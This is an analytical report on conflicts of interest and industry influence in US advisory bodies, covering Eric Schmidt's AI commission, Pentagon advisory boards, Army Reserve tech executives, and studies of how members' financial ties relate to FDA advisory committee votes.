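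The commission's final report proposed chip subsidies close to the amount Congress eventually provided, but Congress had already authorised such subsidies in the fiscal 2021 act. The commission's March 2020 memo dealt with research and trusted supplies for AI hardware, and Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced a bill for factory subsidies that June. *Working the Refs*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns against the influence of technology companies, argues that Schmidt and people close to him did much to shape the eventual law and that his network of investments could benefit. They may well have helped, but chip manufacturers had much more to gain, and Congress had its own reason to act because a chip shortage was stopping car factories.

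Skilled immigration is the clearest case of companies not getting what they wanted. Every technology firm represented on the commission hired foreign engineers and would have welcomed more visas. The commissioners asked for more, and universities and many economists agreed, but Congress refused.

Faster military purchasing is the most likely case of industry influence. Companies represented on the commission sold cloud services to the government, and a quicker process helps newcomers from Silicon Valley more than established weapons manufacturers. The idea predated 2021, but this is weaker evidence against Schmidt's influence than it seems, because he had helped put it on the agenda as chair of a Pentagon board that pushed for it earlier. A disinterested panel might have worried more about dependence on a few suppliers. Even if industry did influence the policy, that does not establish capture,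 because nobody has shown that the pilot harmed the public, and slow purchasing has obvious drawbacks.

Export controls, by contrast, reduced American chip-making machine manufacturers' sales in China, and none of the commissioners worked for one of these companies. The US government had been pressing the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced machines since before the commission's first report, so the commissioners were supporting an existing policy. Besides proposing bill text, the commissioners had a connection to the White House through Matheny, who had held one of the commission's academic seats. He worked there from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article reports that he and staff he brought in had ties to a non-profit organisation funded by a major investor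 in Anthropic, and that some people saw this as a conflict of interest.

In December 2020, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to publish lists of the AI systems they used. The fiscal 2023 act names the commission, as Stanford HAI notes, but only requires the budget office to consider the commission's work when writing guidance. A panel that included civil liberties lawyers would probably have asked for stricter requirements.

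The change to the recruit test is the provision most likely to have originated with the commission, because the idea is unusual. The March 2020 memo proposed adding computational thinking to the aptitude test that military recruits take, and Congress took up the proposal in the fiscal 2021 act. This is good evidence that an advisory body can get its own idea into law. It is not evidence that industry did so, because no commissioner's company stood to earn a noticeable amount from the change.

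The table cannot include proposals that never reached the report. Schmidt and Work wrote that they feared only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the biggest breakthroughs in AI, and they proposed public spending as the remedy. A panel without members from big companies might also have discussed competition law, or the binding limits on AI that the advocacy group EPIC requested. But both were far from the commission's mandate, and a panel of retired generals might have left them out too.

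### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's financial interests went well beyond a seat at one company. In 2022 he still owned about $5.3 billion of stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Northrop. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a count of at least 57 AI investments by venture capital funds that he runs or partly owns. That count is a total for the funds, so some of the investments may have been made before or after the commission.

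The most relevant of the Schmidt holdings Winters lists is Rebellion Defense, a start-up that develops AI for the military and has won several government contracts. Schmidt was an early investor. He also invested in the software company Abacus.AI and owned a fifth of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Winters includes SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company, but Alphabet did not spin it off until 2022, after the commission had closed.

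The public could not check these interests at the time. Schmidt's financial disclosure was far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but the government withheld all of it, even after EPIC sued for the commission's records. He was a special government employee, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute applied to him. A national AI strategy is mostly too broad for that statute to cover, but a subsidy for chip manufacturers is narrower, and without the disclosure outsiders cannot tell whether he needed a waiver to recommend one.

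#### The Chinese connections

Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry While Warning U.S* reports that in 2019, while Schmidt was warning of China's ambitions, a foundation he and his wife control put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings. The commission's final report later described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" in a passage on the competition the West faced.

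The group also obtained emails about Schmidt's trip to China in November 2019. An employee of Schmidt Futures, his private venture, had asked a research director at the commission to suggest people for Schmidt to meet "in a personal capacity", and the director agreed to help. In Beijing, Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who invests in AI companies, and appeared at an event with Neil Shen of Sequoia Capital China. The emails do not show whom the commission's staff suggested, if anyone.

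The investment is poor evidence that Schmidt distorted the commission's advice, because stricter policy towards China would, if anything, have hurt the investment. The use of staff is potentially more serious, however small the favour, because special government employees are not allowed to have subordinates do personal work for them during official time.

#### What his defenders say

No official body appears to have found that Schmidt broke any rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the defense secretary about him in December 2022, after press reports that he had used his positions on the commission and on a Pentagon board for his own financial gain. Warren (2022) called these reports allegations, and warned that serving on advisory boards can give members an unfair advantage in winning contracts. Northrop found no evidence that Google had received preferential treatment in contracts because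 of Schmidt. A spokesperson told Northrop that Schmidt had answered calls to serve from three presidents, and that his charitable work complied with all legal and ethical requirements. Most critics were concerned about his commercial investments, which the statement about his charitable work does not cover.

The commissioners' more general defence was that Congress had wanted people from industry. Asked about the large companies, Chien told reporters that the country needed academia, technology companies, defence contractors and small businesses. The appointments support this defence, since leaders of both parties on the House Armed Services Committee nominated technology executives, knowing whom they worked for. Horvitz pointed out that the commission also consulted academics and civil society groups. The defence justifies having Jassy or Horvitz on the commission, but it does not explain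 why the chair had to be one of the largest private investors in the field or why his disclosure had to stay secret. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, told Northrop that he had no objection to advice from industry, but that industry had been "steering the ship".

Schmidt's prominence also helped the report. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said that most government reports are shelved but this one was not, partly "because of who wrote it". A commission led by a little-known professor would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but perhaps not as many people in Congress would have read its report.

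### The privately funded successor

Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private successor to the commission, in October 2021, the month the commission closed. It was modeled on a private study of American strategy that the Rockefeller family funded in the 1950s and Henry Kissinger directed. Kissinger also lent his name to the new project. According to the Tech Transparency Project, the new project hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including Bajraktari. Its money comes from the same Schmidt foundation that holds the stake in the Hillhouse fund.

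LittleSis, a database of influential people, lists Thornberry among the project's leaders. Thornberry had nominated Schmidt to the public commission and, after leaving Congress, thus joined a private body that Schmidt paid for. Nothing suggests that they arranged this in advance, but a commission member who can offer colleagues, staff and former sponsors their next job has influence that disclosure forms don't record.

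The Special Competitive Studies Project says it aims to make recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness, which is close to the commission's old mandate. Winters quotes a blog post by its staff that attributed protective rules for AI to "FOMO", the fear of missing out, and "virtue signaling". Schmidt expressed a similar view in December 2021, when he suggested waiting until something bad happened before deciding how to regulate.

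The project's effect on policy is much harder to trace than the commission's. It has had access to senior officials, who have appeared with Schmidt and his associates at its events. But it has no mandate from Congress, and no committee has to respond to its recommendations. The fiscal 2022 and 2023 defence acts name the commission, but no statute seems to name the project. Its influence in 2025 and 2026 may be considerable, but there is little public evidence from which to judge it.

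### The recommendations by 2026

The research target now looks far out of reach. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts civilian federal spending on AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That is more than three times the $973 million the government requested for fiscal 2020, but only about a fifth of what the commissioners wanted by fiscal 2025. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Schmidt and Work feared that a few big companies would pull ahead, which has largely happened, and the public funding meant to prevent it fell further short than any other part of their plan.

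An analyst at CNAS (2021) noticed the pattern and regretted that the fiscal 2022 act did too little to recruit talent and support research infrastructure. Immigration policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners.

Some proposals that did not benefit companies have fared better. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, much as the commissioners had urged. The proposed White House council has only a loose counterpart in the Super Intelligence Force, which also coordinates AI policy from the top of government but is not led by the vice president and lacks the legal basis that Congress could have given a council in 2021.

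## Technology executives on Pentagon advisory boards

While Eric Schmidt chaired NSCAI, he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon directly. The Pentagon writes few rules for technology companies but buys a great deal from them, so members of its boards may work for companies that sell what those boards recommend.

If a board persuades the department to spend another $1 billion a year on cloud computing, a company with 30 percent of the market can expect about $300 million of that, even if officials award every contract fairly. Procurement rules mostly protect the choice of supplier, not the earlier decision about what to buy, which is often too broad for recusal law to cover. Board members may also learn what the military wants before their companies' competitors do. But without hearing from sellers, the department would know little about what it could buy.

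### The Defense Policy Board in 2003

The Defense Policy Board has advised secretaries of defense on strategy since 1985. In March 2003, the Center for Public Integrity (2003) found that at least nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defense contracts in the previous two years. Four members were registered lobbyists, but only one lobbied for defense companies. Members' financial disclosures were confidential.

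The $76 billion is weak evidence of influence. Companies such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman would have won large contracts even without ties to the board, and the Center found no evidence that a seat gave a company a decisive advantage. Such evidence would have been hard to find because the board met in secret and neither voted nor wrote reports, so outsiders had no recommendations to compare with later contracts.

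Richard Perle resigned as the board's chair that month but stayed on as a member. The bankrupt telecommunications company Global Crossing had wanted his help persuading the Defense Department to accept its sale to buyers in Hong Kong and Singapore. He stood to earn up to $750,000, according to a New York Times editorial cited by CBS News.

In November 2003 the Pentagon's inspector general cleared Richard Perle. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest and Misuse of Public Office* (2003) explains why the law allowed his work for private clients. Special government employees may not represent a client in a matter they have worked on for the government. Only those who serve more than 60 days a year are also barred from representing clients in any other matter pending in their department. Perle served eight days a year and the board had never discussed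 his clients' cases, so he could lawfully represent a company before the Pentagon while chairing one of its boards.

Investigators also examined an affidavit, drafted for the bankruptcy court, in which Perle claimed that the chairmanship gave him "intimate knowledge of national defense and security issues". They accepted that he had objected to this wording and had signed only after someone wrongly told him it had been removed. Nobody submitted the affidavit, and Global Crossing never paid him. Even so, whoever drafted it evidently thought the title would help justify hiring him.

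The inspector general also found no appearance of a conflict, applying the standard of a reasonable person who knew the rules for special government employees. This test is nearly circular, because conduct the rules allow will rarely look improper to someone who judges it by those rules.

Contractors' links to Pentagon advisers continued after Perle's resignation. In December 2003 the Financial Times reported that Boeing had developed ties with at least six members of the Defense Policy Board while seeking an $18 billion Air Force contract, according to Democracy Now!'s *Boeing's Close Ties With the Defense Policy Board Revealed* (2003). In 2010 USA Today examined a panel that Congress had created to provide an independent view of the Pentagon's four-year strategy. It found that 11 of the 20 members worked for defence contractors as employees, consultants or directors, as Aerospace Manufacturing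 and Design (2010) reported.

### Schmidt's board and its ethics officer

Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, launched the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 because he worried that the military's information technology was falling behind. The Pentagon was spending $38 billion a year on that technology. Carter recruited Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019) reports that three members worked directly or indirectly for Google and two for the defense contractor United Technologies.

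In August 2017 Roma Laster, the federal officer responsible for making sure the board followed the law, warned that Jeff Bezos of Amazon was about to join without having completed a background check. The Pentagon cancelled his swearing-in hours before it was due, and he never took the seat. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had provided everything the department asked for.

Laster also worried about Schmidt's access. Defense Secretary James Mattis let board members travel anywhere and talk to anyone about all but the most secret programmes, though the department said they had the same access under Carter. At one briefing Schmidt asked which company provided the cloud service for a project. When told it was Amazon, he asked whether officials had considered others. Laster recorded this as a "point of concern", since Google was a competitor.

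When Laster, an ethics officer, asked how to apply the travel policy, Schmidt threatened to go to Mattis, according to a grievance she later filed. By her account, her boss told her that Schmidt was a billionaire who "would never accept pushback, warnings or limits". The department removed her from the board in November 2017 and denied the grievance. A former official told Bandler and colleagues that she lost the post because she insisted on the rules, while a supporter of Silicon Valley thought bureaucrats were using rules to slow progress. Schmidt's question about the cloud service may have been innocent, and much of the rest of the story relies on Laster's account. Even so, an ethics officer is a weak check on a chair whom the secretary admires if her superiors can reassign her.

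### Cloud computing and software

Schmidt urged Mattis to move the Pentagon's computing to the cloud, and the department soon planned JEDI, a large cloud contract that would go to one supplier for ten years. Several NSCAI members' companies competed for it. Moving to the cloud was already on the agenda, because the CIA had signed a $600 million cloud contract with Amazon in 2013. A disinterested panel would probably also have recommended the cloud to a department with 2,215 data centres.

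Other people pressed Mattis too. Bezos's staff gave him a sales presentation in Seattle in August 2017. Mattis seems to have made up his mind later on the same trip, after the investor Marc Andreessen told him, "You'd be stupid not to." Neither Bezos nor Andreessen was on the board, so this kind of influence did not require a seat.

Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, and Microsoft won. The inspector general cleared many senior officials of favouring Amazon, although The Intercept (2021) reported that the published audit omitted potentially compromising evidence. The Pentagon scrapped the contract in 2021 and the next year divided a replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The policy that Google's former chairman had recommended thus benefited Google, but also three of its rivals.

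The board's advice on software is easier to trace. *Software Is Never Done* (2019), a study the board wrote at Congress's request, recommended a separate, faster way of buying software, with frequent updates instead of one large delivery after many years. Congress required such a route in the defense act for fiscal 2020, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred one. Commercial software companies had more to gain from this change than traditional weapons manufacturers did. But the older Defense Science Board, which had more scientists and retired officials, had recommended similar methods in 2018, so the companies' interest probably made little difference to the advice.

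Schmidt had a stake in Rebellion Defense, a military AI start-up that Chris Lynch left the Pentagon to found after leading its cloud project. By August 2019, Schmidt was on the company's board of directors while still chairing the Defense Innovation Board. He had to stay out of decisions about Rebellion's contracts, but he could advise the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. The Office of Senator Warren (2022) said that his investments and the lack of public disclosure made Pentagon boards look like a tool for "influence-peddling and profiteering".

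### The AI principles as a test of capture

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed five ethical principles for military AI, and the Department of Defense adopted them in February 2020. The proposal is some evidence against the charge of industry capture, because a board that wanted only to increase its members' sales would have had little reason to propose limits on the product. The strength of that evidence depends on what the principles required.

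| Principle | What the department promised | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for AI systems | How much judgement is appropriate |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | How much bias is acceptable |
| Traceable | Staff understand the systems and can audit methods and data | Whether outsiders can audit them |
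| Reliable | Each system has defined uses and passes tests throughout its life | What counts as passing |
| Governable | People can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | When they must do so |

The principles covered combat and office work, and they applied to the department, which could pass them on to suppliers through contracts. They did not ban any use of AI, even for autonomous weapons or surveillance, and they did not create a regulator or a right to complain.

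The published principles also helped technology companies by making it easier for executives to defend military contracts to their staff. Google's employees had protested in 2018 against Project Maven, in which the company helped the military analyse drone footage, and Google later gave up the work. Testing and documentation cost money, but suppliers could usually include that in the price, and the principles did not take any products off the market.

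The department adopted the principles in recognisable form, but where the board had wanted it to "avoid" unintended bias, officials wrote "minimize". The department, not the board's industry members, weakened that sentence. A disinterested panel might have asked for outside audits, but even it would probably not have proposed a ban on autonomous weapons if it reported to the Pentagon. The principles are therefore fairly weak evidence against the claim that industry had captured the board, because they placed so little burden on the members' companies.

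By 2026 the department was moving away from the principles. Its January strategy for speeding up the use of AI did not mention them, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). Under the strategy, officials had to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic's researchers worried that the department might ask them to change their models in ways that broke the company's guidelines. One official replied that the Pentagon, not its suppliers, should decide on lawful use and safeguards.

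In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In this dispute Anthropic, the seller, wanted limits and the Pentagon refused them, which is the opposite of what critics of industry advisers usually fear.

### The dismissals of 2021 and 2025

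Two defense secretaries have since cleared out most of the Pentagon's boards. In early 2021 Lloyd Austin reviewed 42 panels with more than 600 members and dismissed the members of 31 panels. A senior official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that Austin was reacting to the previous acting secretary, who had removed dozens of members after President Trump lost the election and rushed in replacements, including Corey Lewandowski, Trump's former campaign manager. The members' ties to contractors were not the reason for Austin's dismissals.

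The review changed who sat on the boards more than how they worked. Michael Bloomberg, whose company sells financial data and software, became chair of the Defense Innovation Board in 2022, and the review does not appear to have produced any limit on industry seats. In its last days under Bloomberg, the board recommended a larger budget for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that helps companies new to defence sell to the military (Albon, 2025, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). Congress gave the unit another $2 billion in July 2025. But it had raised the unit's budget to nearly $1 billion in 2024, so the board was recommending a policy that Congress already supported.

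Hegseth's office ordered another review in March 2025, asking officials what each board cost, how its advice had helped, and how it fitted the President's goals, but not whether members had financial conflicts. On April 23 Hegseth ended the service of all members of the boards under review, calling for "fresh thinking to drive bold changes" (Department of Defense, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, 2025). *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025) reported that the order spared boards whose members the President or Congress appoints. The Intercept (2025) reported that the order came shortly after an aide whom Hegseth had fired criticised the boards in an interview with Tucker Carlson. The interview may have affected the timing, but the review had begun weeks earlier.

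### The boards in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Science Board into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board. It may have up to 40 members and had 33 by late May. The U.S. Department of War's *Department of War Announces Second Round of Appointments* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department, names them but not their employers. Fifteen have doctorates and eight are retired military officers. The chair, Milan Nikolich, comes from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the Pentagon. Members from industry include the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire and David Norquist, a former deputy secretary who has led a defence industry association. On paper, the board has far more technical expertise than the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

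The merged Science, Technology and Innovation Board is subject to FACA and tells the public that it has a membership balance plan, although federal rules no longer require one. The Defense Innovation Board used to hold public meetings, whereas the Defense Science Board met in private. The new board followed the Defense Science Board's practice in May 2026, when it closed a three-day meeting in Alabama, including its votes. The Department of Defense said in *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) that classified material ran through the whole discussion. That is plausible for a meeting about a missile test site in the Pacific. Closing meetings would be harder to justify for the board's other early assignment, faster and safer delivery of software, where suppliers have more at stake.

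The Defense Policy Board lacked a full membership for 14 months, until Hegseth named 15 people in June 2026. Robert Lighthizer, the former trade representative, chairs the board. NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* describes the members as allies of the President, and most are former officials, politicians or conservative writers, not executives.

The clearest exception is Andreessen, who now also sits on PCAST and helps lead the Federal Reserve's AI task force. His venture capital firm has invested in the weapons company Anduril and other military start-ups. He could present his views without a seat on the board, as he did in 2017, but the seat also gives him regular briefings on military strategy. If the board still works as it did in 2003, without votes or reports, it will be very hard for the public to learn what he recommended.

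### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army began taking advice from technology executives by making them officers instead of putting them on a board. The first four became part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Someone from the internet company Cloudflare, someone from the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and a former Reddit executive joined in June 2026. Members of their unit, Detachment 201, must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*.

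Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the Army commissioned the executives instead of hiring them as civilian advisers because they wanted to serve and because soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform. The legal differences between officers and civilian advisers matter more for the public than these reasons do.

| | Member of a Pentagon board under FACA | Executive in the Army Reserve |
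|---|---|---|
| Usual legal status | Special government employee | Special government employee while on active duty only for training |
| Balanced membership | Required | Not required if members advise individually |
| Notices and minutes of meetings | Required, even for closed meetings | Not required if members advise individually |
| May advise on a matter affecting the employer's whole industry | Often, if the member owns no shares | Only with a waiver or another exemption |
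| Easier test for a waiver | Available | Not available |

The commission therefore comes with less openness but, on paper, stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Sankar reportedly holds more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options, so he would need a waiver to advise the Army on any particular matter that directly affected the company.

The Army's account of recusal has changed, or at least become clearer. When it announced Detachment 201, a spokesman promised firewalls and said the four executives would work on broad subjects such as recruiting and training technical staff, not large purchases, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form ‘Detachment 201’* (2025). Two weeks later, Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the executives would not recuse themselves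 from business dealings with the Defense Department. Most of the nearly two dozen officials and analysts Military.com interviewed liked the idea of recruiting such people but worried about how the Army had done it.

A year later, a spokesman said that members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their finances. He added that they file confidential disclosures, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars members from choosing vendors, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The Army may have tightened its rules after the criticism. Both accounts could also be right, because an executive could stay out of Palantir's business while in uniform and still sell Palantir's software to the Pentagon the next day as a civilian.

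Miller said that Sankar could not work on AI programmes as a reservist but had helped manage talent. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group as a whole with influencing the analysis of munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. Some of this work is close to what members' companies sell, since Palantir's main business is data analysis software. The Army has not published who worked on what or what they recommended, so outsiders cannot check whether the recusals worked or whether the advice was good.

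The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, asked the inspector general in July 2025 to investigate. In its letter, quoted by MeriTalk, the group warned of "a real risk that these individuals may engage in self-dealing". The inspector general does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

The companies' later contracts are poor evidence either way. OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the first ceremony, too soon for Weil's advice as an officer to have produced it. In September 2026 the Army awarded Palantir and Anduril $192 million in orders for TITAN, a battlefield intelligence system (Lawrence, 2026, *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*). But Palantir had won the prototype contract in March 2024, 15 months before Sankar became an officer.

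## What studies of advisory committees have measured

Contracts and recusals rarely show whether a member's interests changed the advice. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes consults a committee of outside experts before deciding whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. An official reads out the members' financial ties at the start of the meeting, the members vote yes or no on the drug, and the agency publishes a transcript, so anyone can compare the votes with the ties. AI panels leave no comparable record, so studies of influence on AI policy have had to use interviews, news articles and public comments.

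### Votes on drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers all 221 meetings that 16 of the FDA's drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had earlier threatened to sue the FDA to get more disclosure. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a tie to an affected company, most often through consulting work or shares. Only about 1 percent of members' appearances led to recusal.

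Only 76 of the meetings included a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. Within each meeting, the researchers compared the votes of people with and without ties. They left out unanimous votes, which cannot show a difference between the two groups. People with a tie to any affected company were 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug. For example, if 60 percent of those without ties voted yes, about 66 percent of those with ties would.

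People with ties to a competitor of the sponsor (the company seeking approval) were 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug, although its approval would presumably hurt the competitor. People with ties to the sponsor seemed less likely to vote for it, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA might already have screened out the worst sponsor ties, or that a tie to any drug company might reflect a friendly attitude toward the industry.

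The FDA read the same figures as evidence against bias, because a committee member who advises a competitor and votes for the drug is voting against that competitor's interest. It then paid a consulting firm to extend the study. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) added 98 meetings to 74 of the original ones, including some on medical devices and on biological products such as vaccines. They found no evidence that a financial interest made members more likely to vote in its favor. They left out 69 device meetings at which the committee voted on approval with conditions, because a conditional yes is hard to classify.

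*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 people at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough to separate people whose only tie was to the sponsor from people who also had ties to its competitors. The results are in odds, the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The last column of the table converts them into percentages for a drug that 60 percent of members without ties would support.

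| Member's tie | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members without ties | Chance of a yes vote in the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60 percent |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high, which could easily be chance | 64 percent |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times as high | 69 percent |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high | 88 percent |

Kanter (formerly Pham-Kanter) has also estimated the average effect of a sponsor tie at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, which is close to the table's figure for people tied only to the sponsor. Earlier researchers may have missed the effect partly because they had fewer votes to analyze, and partly because they did not separate people tied only to the sponsor from those who also worked for competitors.

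The difference may plausibly arise because a doctor who advises five rival companies loses little if one of their drugs fails, whereas a doctor who advises only the sponsor may have worked on the drug for years. But companies also invite doctors who already believe in their products, in which case the tie reflects the doctor's opinion rather than causing it. *Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, raises the further problem that people with industry ties may also have more relevant expertise. They might then vote differently because they understand the drug better.

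Other details in the data also suggest that the kind of tie matters. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) linked more favourable votes to owning a stake only in the sponsor, or giving paid talks only for it. People who received speaking fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour the sponsor than people without ties. With this many comparisons, some results may be due to chance, but the effect of advisory board seats is large enough to take seriously.

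In the newest review of this research, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand found 18 studies from 2006 to 2022, with mixed evidence on whether members' ties affect their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The agency does not screen these speakers as it screens members, and Lurie and colleagues counted 47 instances of a sponsor flying a speaker in. Screening may be one reason why members' ties show a weaker effect.

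### When a biased vote changes the result

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the people who had ties, and the result did not change at any meeting. The Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its rules were working. It also said that none of the results at 221 meetings would have changed, but the recount covered only the 76 meetings with a suitable vote, and at 33 of those no voter had a tie.

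Members can be biased without affecting the outcome. Suppose three of a committee's 12 members consult only for the sponsor, and all three vote yes because of that work. Without it, they would have split roughly as their nine colleagues did.

| | Strong drug | Borderline drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members without ties | 7 yes, 2 no | 4 yes, 5 no |
| Three members with ties | 3 yes | 3 yes |
| Result | 10 to 2 in favour | 7 to 5 in favour |
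| Result without the three | 7 to 2 in favour | 5 to 4 against |
| Result with three unbiased replacements | 9 to 3 in favour | 7 to 5 against |

The ties add one yes vote for the strong drug and two for the borderline drug, but they change the outcome only for the borderline drug. Real votes are seldom this close. Of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed, 34 were unanimous. The average bias is also smaller than in the example. If a sponsor tie raises the chance of a yes vote by 10 percentage points, three members with ties add only 0.3 of a vote on average.

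Members with conflicts of interest can still change a committee's recommendation. In 2005 an FDA committee considered whether three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors were too dangerous to sell. Lurie and colleagues report that people who had consulted for the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent among people without conflicts. Without the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The 2006 study did not include this meeting because it took place after the period covered and the FDA had classified it as a general meeting, not one about a specific product.

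In the 2006 study, removing the people with ties made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at only eight. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because unanimous votes in favour were common, and removing any member from a 12 to 0 vote shrinks the margin. The comparison within meetings is better evidence.

Recounting a vote without the conflicted members also cannot remove their influence on how others voted. If a respected consultant to the sponsor persuades two colleagues to change their minds, those two votes remain when the researcher deletes the consultant's. To look for this influence, Lurie and colleagues tested whether committees with more conflicts voted more favourably overall, and found no relationship. This is some evidence against strong persuasion, but committees judge different drugs, and that variation could easily hide the effect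 of a few persuasive members.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a study of prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021, reports that the FDA followed its advisory committees' votes in most cases. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

The FDA also consulted fewer committees over those years and asked for fewer votes. Its commissioner, Robert Califf, later said people should pay less attention to the votes. The consumer group CSPI (2024) told the agency that committees should keep voting. If committees stop voting, researchers will lose the only outcome they can count.

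### Who gets a seat

Studies of committee votes look only at members who have already been chosen, so they don't measure the effect of selection. Selection could matter more than financial ties, because a panel of people who already agree will give the same advice even if none of them has money at stake.

The FDA advertises committee vacancies, and its staff also recruit at professional conferences. Ackerley and colleagues describe committees of about ten standing members, mostly academics and doctors, with seats for consumers, patients and industry. The industry representatives cannot vote. In Lurie and colleagues' data, conflict rates ranged from 10 percent of appearances on the reproductive health committee to 51 percent on the anaesthetics committee. Seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20 percent or less, which suggests that the agency could often find experts without conflicts when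 it tried.

Seats for patients and consumers do not guarantee independence either, because some patient organisations receive money from drug companies. At the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied, patient groups disclosed an organisational conflict in 44 testimonies, and in 32 of these they reported receiving money from a company that the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) examined the same problem among committee members in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, and argue that the FDA has paid less attention to the ties of these representatives than to those of its scientists.

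Members' financial ties can also all favour the same side. *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study* identifies members with financial ties to agricultural biotechnology companies, but none with ties to private organisations that would profit from restricting genetically engineered crops. This is weaker evidence of biased selection than it seems, because few organisations have much to gain from such restrictions. Similarly, many companies profit if governments encourage AI, while those who might lose from it, such as workers and artists, rarely pay experts to advise them.

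Membership may reflect influence that groups already had. In a 2001 study of the council that advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on drinking water, the political scientists Steven Balla and John Wright argued that appointments tended to match the interest groups that had been active when Congress debated the subject. If this is typical, a panel full of companies may show that an industry was powerful before the panel existed, much as technology executives had the President's attention before he gave them seats.

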